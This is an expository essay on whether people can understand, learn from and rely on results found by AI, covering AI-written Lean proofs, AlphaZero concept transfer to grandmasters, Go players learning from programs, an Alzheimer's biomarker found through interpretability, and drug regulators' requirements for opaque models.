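Once a theorem is proved, readers can use it without going through the argument again. Letovsky (2026) builds on this idea in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. He suggests judging how comprehensible a proof is partly by its size, given a shared library of definitions and results. Once the library defines a group, for example, a proof can use the idea in a single word. An AI system that fails to define a recurring pattern can make its proofs longer and harder to follow. If Letovsky is right, bad writing and missing concepts are partly the same problem, because someone has to invent the definition that would make the proof short.

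Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured a simple version of this in Lean. When a proof needs the same argument several times, its author can prove it once as an intermediate claim, name it and refer to it afterwards. Suppose that a proof uses each of two 10-step arguments three times and has 20 other steps. Written out in full, it has 80 steps. To name one of the arguments, the author needs 10 steps to prove it, one to name it and three to refer to it. These 14 steps replace 30, so the proof shrinks to 64 steps. Naming both arguments would shrink it to 48. Aryal measures compression on a logarithmic scale, so an author who names only one argument achieves

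log(80/64) / log(80/48) ≈ 0.44,

or 44% of the available compression.

Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 projects from the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Their proofs achieved 31% of the available compression, compared with 73% in mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed. Part of the difference comes from Lean commands that automatically prove routine facts and write long, repetitive certificates into the proof. An author can't name anything inside a certificate, and OpenAI's proofs use these commands much more often. Among proofs that don't use them, the figures are 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib. The polishing that mathlib's proofs get in review can't explain much of the remaining gap, because less polished human research projects reached 82%.

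Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs save no space. In 40% of the proofs, the proof is longer with the claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. But a claim can help a reader without saving space. To prove that *a* ≤ *c* + 1 when *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, an author might first state that *a* ≤ *c*. Lean can check the proof without that line, but the line may help a beginner. Mathlib's contributors use about three-quarters of their own intermediate claims only once.

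The difference between 31% and 73% also matters less than it seems to. By Aryal's averages, naming repeated arguments could make OpenAI's proofs about 8% shorter than if they were written out in full, and the useful claims already in them make them about 2% shorter. For mathlib, the figures are nearly 3% and 2%. Naming the repetitions that the model missed would halve the length of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs. Repetition of this kind can hardly be the main reason experts find a paper unreadable.

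However, Aryal counts only identical repetitions. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different cases, and such lemmas are closer to the missing definitions Letovsky has in mind. Nobody has yet measured on such a scale how often AI proofs miss them. The measurements also concern Lean code, which can differ from the paper people read, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

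The kinds of step that the proofs use are better evidence of a distinct AI style. Aryal removed the names from each step, leaving only its logical form, and compared how common the different forms were. By this measure, OpenAI's projects were 5.8 times as far from mathlib as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. Counting each automated certificate as a single step reduced the ratio to 3.7 for OpenAI's projects and to 1.1 for the human research projects. OpenAI's projects may cover different subjects from mathlib, which would account for some of the difference.

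### Writing that is too smooth

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) found that AI systems write mathematics with nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas. They also tend not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. Tao was writing in August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. When human authors find a step difficult, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. AI may remove them along with the typing errors, making hard steps look like easy ones and leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young mathematician, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling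 through them.

Tao bases this on experience and offers no measurements. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of students the same proof, but removing the author's signs of difficulty from one group's copy. Both groups would then try to adapt the argument to a new problem.

Some readers simply find the writing hard to read. In an article republished by Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of OpenAI's October papers because it solved one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

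Bad writing isn't inevitable, though. First Proof, an independent project, gave four AI systems ten research problems with no solutions posted online. Experts judged both the mathematics and the writing, and for seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed at most minor revisions. Tao says that if AI systems can soon do a fair share of research mathematics, their exposition should improve considerably too.

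The best evidence that writing is a large part of the problem comes from rewritten proofs. If specialists can follow a proof after someone has rewritten it, its concepts were within their reach. Lei and Ren's partly reworked version of the Navier–Stokes proof is an example. People at OpenAI also seem to think rewriting is needed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had one of its most important October papers edited by hand to make it more readable.

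### 722 papers in one day

That paper was one of 722 that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

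About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Cosme Llópez (2026) later noted in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that some of the formal statements appear weaker than what the papers claim.

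The paper that OpenAI had edited by hand concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver near the edge of the region where the real part is between 0 and 1. The 199-page paper claims to exclude all zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. If that description is right, even a result this surprising does not need an unfamiliar concept.

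Other papers are harder to judge because they depend on one another. One 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check all three papers before trusting it.

OpenAI consulted its independent advisory group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose their models, prompts and computing costs, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI did not name the model and published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* lists a solution of the four-dimensional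 Kakeya conjecture among the main claims and says the group confirmed the breakthroughs. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

Later in October, OpenAI said that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow with their size. Cosme Llópez also cites a count showing that the share of new mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August. Some of that increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI's contribution.

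### Proof digestion

Tao's essay explains why so many results can leave mathematicians with little new understanding. He divides problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians referee it, accept it and use its ideas in their own work.
5. The result enters textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof.

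Tao calls the work after verification "proof digestion". AI speeds up the first two stages most. The fourth depends on other people, so an author can encourage it with good writing but can't complete it alone. The fifth is the slowest, and he thinks it is the most valuable. If proofs reach a stage faster than people can handle them, they pile up, which he calls "proof indigestion". Some of the strain is older than AI, since the literature was already growing and referees were short of time.

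Lei and Ren spent about two months on the Navier–Stokes proof. If each of the 372 problems in the backlog took two specialists two months, the work would take one person about 124 years. Most of the papers are probably much easier, and mathematicians explained the unit distance proof within days. But for many of these problems, only a few people have the right background, and they have their own research to do.

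Quantity is therefore a good explanation for why most of the October results remain unexplained, but not for why a specialist reading a single paper on his favourite problem can't understand it. Quantity and bad writing make each other worse, because a badly written paper takes more of an expert's time, and experts with hundreds of papers to choose from will give up on it sooner.

OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Tao goes further and suggests that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that mathematicians regard a proof as incomplete if nobody can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. A model wrote the October papers, so someone will have to learn each proof from the paper before anyone can give such a talk.

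## Can people be taught concepts that a machine found?

When mathematicians have had time to work through AI proofs, they have mostly found ideas they already knew. A harder test is to look inside a machine for a concept that people lack and then try to teach it to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). People have studied chess for centuries, and programs now play it far better than any person.

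AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. Those concepts can't have come from human games, so this is better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement between networks that learned from human captions, though chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not share.

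### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions to try sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero follows the most promising sequence.

Schut and colleagues assume that the network stores a concept as a direction in its internal space, which amounts to a weighted sum of its internal values. To find one, they compare the sequence AlphaZero prefers with sequences it considered and rejected. They then look for a weighted sum that is higher at every step of the preferred sequence. Suppose the network had only three internal values:

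| | Preferred sequence | Rejected sequence |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 2, 1, 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| After the second move | 4, 2, 6 | 3, 1, 7 |

The first value is higher in the preferred sequence both times. The second and third values are each higher once and lower once. The simplest direction therefore gives the first value a weight of 1 and ignores the others. Many other combinations would also work, so Schut and colleagues choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 values. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they look for a weighted sum that is lower in the preferred sequence.

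A direction that comes from one position might apply only to that position, so Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same weighted sum separates AlphaZero's preferred sequence from a rejected one. These positions serve as examples of the concept.

They also wanted advanced concepts, so they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so it would score about 61% of the points against the weaker one.

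### Which concepts survived

Schut and colleagues next checked whether another network could learn each concept. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, they learned what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

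The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of human directions. In one layer, AlphaZero's games had about 5% more independent directions than the human games (8,269 against 7,857), which left room for concepts absent from the human games. But games are an indirect measure of what people know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but choose a simpler one that is good enough to win.

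Choosing a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. Many of the rejected concepts may have been so familiar that every available student already knew them. But the procedure also discards any concept that one network cannot learn from another, and people might well be unable to learn those concepts too. The study can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, but not how many.

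### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts that the others did not. They solved about four puzzles for each concept, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

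| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change gives a borderline result. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of scores rising for at least 8 of the 10 concepts where they changed.

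The study had no control group, which is a bigger problem than its size. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only to look for strange, quiet moves, which would raise the score on any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are hard to influence this way because they always look for non-obvious moves. The student networks did have a control, because some trained on random positions. A similar control for people would be a second group of grandmasters who study random AlphaZero positions and then attempt the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

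### What the grandmasters learned

One of the puzzles shows what AlphaZero's ideas look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5, which invites Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White then has the better position, but would be losing if the black pawn were still on h7.

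Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares to sacrifice one of the pawns near its own king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear, but they suggest that both use short-term threats to improve the placement of the pieces in the long run. After studying this concept, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

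Every part of these plans is familiar to strong players, who know how to provoke a weakness and that the benefits of a sacrifice can come slowly. The grandmaster found the combination useful but "not natural". So AlphaZero's concept, if it is one, seems to be a new way to combine human concepts. People may be able to use it but can't yet state it, which will make it hard to discuss or to teach without the program.

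Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, because words already have meanings, so they used puzzles instead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts. A direction in AlphaZero's network would be reasonable to name, since a program can use it to find as many examples as a learner wants.

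But naming a concept does not explain it. Physicists gained from the word "entropy" because they could also define it and calculate with it. Hewitt and colleagues' demonstration was more modest. It included a made-up word that controls the length of a language model's answers, a property people could already describe. To test whether new words help people learn, researchers could give two groups the same chess puzzles, teach only one group a new word for each concept, and compare the groups' results on new puzzles.

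### A test with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the control group that the chess study lacked. The researchers paid 1,155 people to solve puzzles in which a player makes ten moves through a network of linked points. Each link either raises the player's score by as much as 400 points or lowers it by as much as 50. The best strategy is to take some losing links early, because they lead to links worth 400 points that a player who avoids losses never reaches.

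The researchers arranged people into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks and found the best strategy. Everyone in the later generations was human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the puzzles themselves.

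In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups with programs. In 9 of these groups, at least one person in every later generation used it, while in the other 6 it died out. The generation that learned directly from the programs scored about 400 points more than the same generation in the groups without programs, and the last generation still scored about 230 more. In each later generation of the groups with programs, 30% to 50% of people also described the strategy in writing, although they knew the next generation would not see what they wrote.

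This is much stronger evidence than the grandmasters' scores that people can be taught what a machine found, but the idea was much easier. Anyone can state the strategy in a sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that people would rarely find it but could easily learn it. The players' reluctance to lose points kept them from trying it. The experiment therefore shows that people can fail to discover something they could easily learn, so a surprising result from a machine need not involve a concept that is hard to learn.

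The visible scores also mattered, since about 87% of players chose to learn from the highest scorer available. A scientist choosing between a familiar theory and a machine's unfamiliar one may have to wait years for an equally clear sign of which is better.

Brinkmann and colleagues place AlphaFold at the other extreme, as a discovery that people can use but not learn, because it has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. They did not test whether people could learn from it, so it is safer to say that people have not yet done so than that they cannot. Nobody appears to have tried to teach people concepts from protein models, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

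### Go after 2016

Professional players of the board game Go have been learning from machines for about a decade. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move, move 37 of the second game. Programs of similar strength became publicly available in 2017, and players now use them as tutors.

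In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the records, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

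Something else, such as better training, could have improved the players' decisions at the same time. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also describes a study in which decision quality began to rise in 2017, when a strong free program came out, and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

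So access to the programs improved the players' moves, but whether it gave them new concepts is less clear. Since 2017, professionals have chosen the same moves as the programs much more often, but a player can copy an opening without knowing why it works. Some of the new moves that Shin and colleagues counted could also have been copied from a program. Memorised moves stop helping once a game reaches an unfamiliar position, where players need some general idea of what to do. Better decisions late in the game, in positions that the players had never studied with a program, would therefore be good evidence of learning.

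A player who learns from a program may still understand only part of what it does. Carter notes that today's chess grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation, yet they often trust top programs' moves that they can't fully understand.

### From the retina to Alzheimer's disease

Neural networks can identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists had not known how to do. In 2023, Delavari and colleagues examined which parts of the images one such network relied on and used these to form hypotheses about visible features, such as the branching of the blood vessels. They tested the hypotheses on new images and taught the features that held up to ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and did much better afterwards. Because the researchers described the features in words before teaching them, the doctors could say what they were looking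 for. The features were simple, though, and doctors rarely need to identify a patient's sex this way.

Learning a new sign of disease from a machine would be more useful. In 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente claimed to have found one for Alzheimer's disease by examining Prima Mente's model Pleiades. The model was trained on human DNA, including methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the companies used Pleiades to study fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. They trained a classifier on top of the model to recognise Alzheimer's, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

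The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. They used a sparse autoencoder and found that nine of the model's features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments.

They then tested whether fragment length could distinguish patients from healthy people without the model. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for 2,478 in total. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the data and combined them in a simple formula. On 25 people from a different study, the formula scored 0.78. This is the chance that it rates a random patient as more likely to have the disease than a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. Similar formulas based on methylation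 or on the cell types the DNA came from scored about 0.55, and all three kinds of measure together scored 0.84.

The test included only 25 people, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. They overlap so much that the test can't show which measure is better. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The combined formula did no better than guessing on data from people with Parkinson's disease. This might mean that the formula is specific to Alzheimer's, as Goodfire suggests, or that it doesn't work well on new data.

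Goodfire's *Life Sciences* presents this as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. If the finding holds up, it will be a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, but fragment length is not a new concept. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* calls fragment length one of the most comprehensively studied features of DNA in the blood, and cancer researchers already use it to look for tumours. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, measured it in 48 stroke patients.

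Biologists know why certain lengths are common. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, which protect it from being cut when the cell dies, so most fragments in the blood are about 167 DNA letters long, the length that fits around one spool. Goodfire found that the model represents lengths near 167 in a distinctive way. The formula for Alzheimer's relies heavily on the share of fragments too short to go around a spool.

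Biologists could understand the finding without being taught a new concept, because the model had led them to a quantity they could already measure. Goodfire describes the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. That helps when a blood sample contains thousands of possible signals, but it also makes this an easier case than AlphaZero's, where the directions had no names. No one outside the two companies seems to have confirmed the result yet, and Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. Even if those tests succeed, researchers will need laboratory experiments to find out why the fragments are shorter in people with the disease.

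## Can a result be relied on when nobody can explain it?

If larger tests confirm that short DNA fragments in the blood are a sign of Alzheimer's disease, doctors could use the sign before anyone knows why the fragments are short. Whether that would be wise depends on what the tests covered. Researchers can check a result in several ways without explaining it, but none of these ways checks everything.

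### Checks that need no explanation

A Lean proof gives the strongest guarantee. The computer checks that every step follows, however strange the argument, but it cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about negative numbers but mistakenly tells Lean that *x* is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number is less than 0, so Lean will accept a proof that every *x* less than 0 equals 7. The proof is valid, but it establishes nothing about negative numbers. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that formal verification shows only that a formalised statement follows, given the formalisation and a checker that people trust.

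To catch such a mistake, someone has to read the statement. This is manageable for a short statement, like that of the October result on the zeta function, but harder for a theorem that depends on a long series of new definitions. So people who rely on Lean can skip the explanation, but they still have to understand what the theorem claims. The Navier–Stokes proof showed that they also can't assume the code follows the argument in the accompanying paper.

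Direct testing shows that one object has one property. For example, it can confirm that FunSearch's 512 points form a cap set, but it can't rule out a larger one. If the test is a simulation, as it was for the gravitational-wave detectors, the result also depends on what the simulation includes.

Developers usually check a model's predictions on held-out data, which are cases they kept out of training. A model with error rate *q* gets all *n* cases right with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*. So if a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 cases, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%. But this applies only to cases from the same source as the ones tested.

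A prediction can pass this check and still be dangerous to act on. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model trained on hospital records could learn that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A test on held-out records from the same hospitals would confirm it. But if a hospital used the prediction to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

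In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck, including differences in undiscovered causes of illness. If the treated group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment works on average for people like those in the trial.

A drug can help patients on average and still harm some of them. If it raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in four-fifths of patients and lowers it by 10 points in the rest, a trial will find a gain of about 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). Doctors who don't know how the drug works may have little idea which patients it will harm. They will also have trouble judging whether it will help people who were too old or too ill to join the trial.

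### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors relied on unexplained results long before AI. Lithium has stabilised the moods of people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and nobody is sure how. Heidari and Mohseni cite both lithium and general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism.

This history supports a general argument for using opaque models in medicine. Knowledge of how diseases work is patchy, so a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment. Theory has sometimes misled doctors badly. For example, many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. One large trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and deaths than those who did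 not.

Doctors can't always explain their own judgement either. An experienced doctor may adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to describe the rule she is using. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis or unnecessary tests. On this argument, patients are better protected if developers prove that a model is accurate for one specified task and hospitals use it only for that task. The pneumonia model would then be good at predicting who dies under normal care, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care.

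Caruana and colleagues instead preferred a less accurate model that people could read, because they could see the asthma pattern in it and correct it.

The best reason for wanting an explanation is that people can use it to work out where a result will stop working. The usual explanation of the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Anyone who knows this can predict that the law will fail when a gas is so compressed that its molecules are close together, even if nobody has tested it there. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a community needs understanding to anticipate and correct failures, because a system that has been accurate so far may not be accurate in a new area. Shalyt and colleagues say that the limits of a model are harder to find when it predicts without explaining.

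Even with lithium, doctors depend on a partial explanation. They know the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium. A patient who becomes dehydrated or short of salt retains more of the drug, so a normal dose can become toxic. Knowing this helps doctors use lithium safely, though it doesn't explain why the drug steadies people's moods.

How far an explanation can be trusted depends on how well it has been tested. Physicists have tested theirs well enough to rely on them in unfamiliar cases. In much of medicine, a plausible but untested explanation can create false confidence, as it did with the vitamins, and it is safer to run a trial in the new group of patients. But trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can run one for every kind of patient.

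### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that much of the worry about opaque models ignores how scientists use them. Philosophers have long separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a dream or an opaque model, as long as the reasons for believing it do not depend on where it came from.

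One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians can calculate a number called the signature of a knot from its algebra and measure the geometry of the space around the knot. They suspected that the two were related but had no specific claim to prove. Researchers therefore trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the two were probably related.

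They then checked which measurements mattered most to the network's predictions, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first guess, corrected it and proved the result. For a large class of knots called hyperbolic knots, there is a fixed number *c* such that every knot *K* satisfies

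|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³,

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof does not use the network at all. If the network had been right only by accident, the theorem would still be true.

Duede also describes a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these measures were relevant, but they could now build them into a theory and test it by the usual methods.

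Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat a model's output as the finding itself. He gives AI protein-structure prediction as an example, and says that accuracy on held-out data usually falls short of the justification most disciplines require. But a biologist can also treat a structure from AlphaFold as a hypothesis, by using it to choose her next experiment. She treats the same structure as a finding if she reports it without doing any experiment.

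Duede drew his distinction before AI systems produced long proofs of open problems, but it still works for the Navier–Stokes theorem. People have reason to believe the theorem because anyone can check its Lean proof without knowing how the model found it. But the distinction concerns only whether people have good reason to believe a result, not whether they can explain it.

### What drug regulators ask for

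The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that companies use to discover drugs. A company can find a molecule with a model that nobody understands, but it still has to show that the molecule is safe and effective.

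For models that produce evidence, the FDA recommends seven steps. Suppose a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital overnight. The company would:

1. define the question;
2. define the model's role, or context of use, such as whether a doctor also examines each participant;
3. assess the risk, which is high if the model decides alone and a missed reaction could be fatal;
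4. write a plan for showing that the model can be trusted in that role, including a description of its data and training;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any changes to the plan;
7. decide whether the model is good enough for the role.

Tests of a model should be stricter when the risk is higher. The FDA defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance in a particular context of use. This definition is close to what defenders of opaque medical models want, because a company can provide evidence that its model performs well without explaining how it reaches each answer.

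None of this is binding, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called the guidance a draft in mid-2026, though the agency had dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components by the end of 2023. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made it uncertain how quickly the agency would advance its AI plans.

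In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. According to the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, they include a clear context of use, good documentation of data and performance tests that match the risk. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that following them is voluntary for now. European regulators discussed AI with drug companies again on 5 October, but ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek* (2026) reports that these talks do not introduce new binding requirements.

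Canada's Drug Agency, which assesses medicines and other health technologies, gives explanation more weight. It recently issued guidance on evidence that companies extract from sources such as patient records. Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE* reports that the agency wants companies to keep an explainable, non-AI method as their main one if it can give robust results. The agency also expects extra validation when a company uses AI to work out what caused an effect.

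Companies remain responsible for what their AI tools produce. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April warning letter from the FDA to a manufacturer that had used AI to write its drug specifications and production records. When inspectors found gaps in the company's checks on its manufacturing process, its representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not mentioned them.

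### Labelling results that nobody can explain

In an October 2026 paper, Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists track which results people understand. They call a finding *verified* if methods that the research community accepts have confirmed it. It is also *understood* if members of the community can explain, defend and challenge it. Under their proposal, a paper reporting an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why the result holds.

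Heidari and Mohseni would require later papers to disclose when they rely on an unexplained result. Otherwise, a reader could follow every line of a new argument without realising that it depends on something nobody understands. They also want funders to pay for explaining verified results, starting with those that many other findings depend on and those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

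Heidari and Mohseni think these labels would be easier to enforce than rules about using AI. Nobody can see whether a researcher consulted a chatbot in private, but a reviewer can ask an author who claims to understand a result to explain it. They disclose that Claude drafted the section containing these rules from Mohseni's outline. By their own standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim in the section.

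When people understand a result only in part, as with the four-colour theorem, a sentence describing what they can and cannot explain would be more useful than a yes-or-no label.

The opposing view is that waiting for people to understand results slows progress. If AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting that people understand the research could lead to avoidable deaths. Shalyt and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that AI systems might develop mathematics they can communicate to one another but not to people. Trying to make it understandable to humans "might just slow down progress". They don't endorse this view, and argue that physics will still need explicit theories that experiments can refute.

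Heidari and Mohseni reply that labelling a result does not delay its use. Doctors could prescribe an AI-found treatment that had passed clinical trials while researchers worked out why it helped. Labelling is less strict than Tao's suggestion that authors not publish a result until they can explain it in a talk.

In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would even let researchers leave the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected or their representatives agreed through a democratic process. The researchers would also have to disclose what they had done, and explaining the results would become a priority afterwards. The democratic decision may be the hardest condition to meet, because an emergency leaves little time for one.

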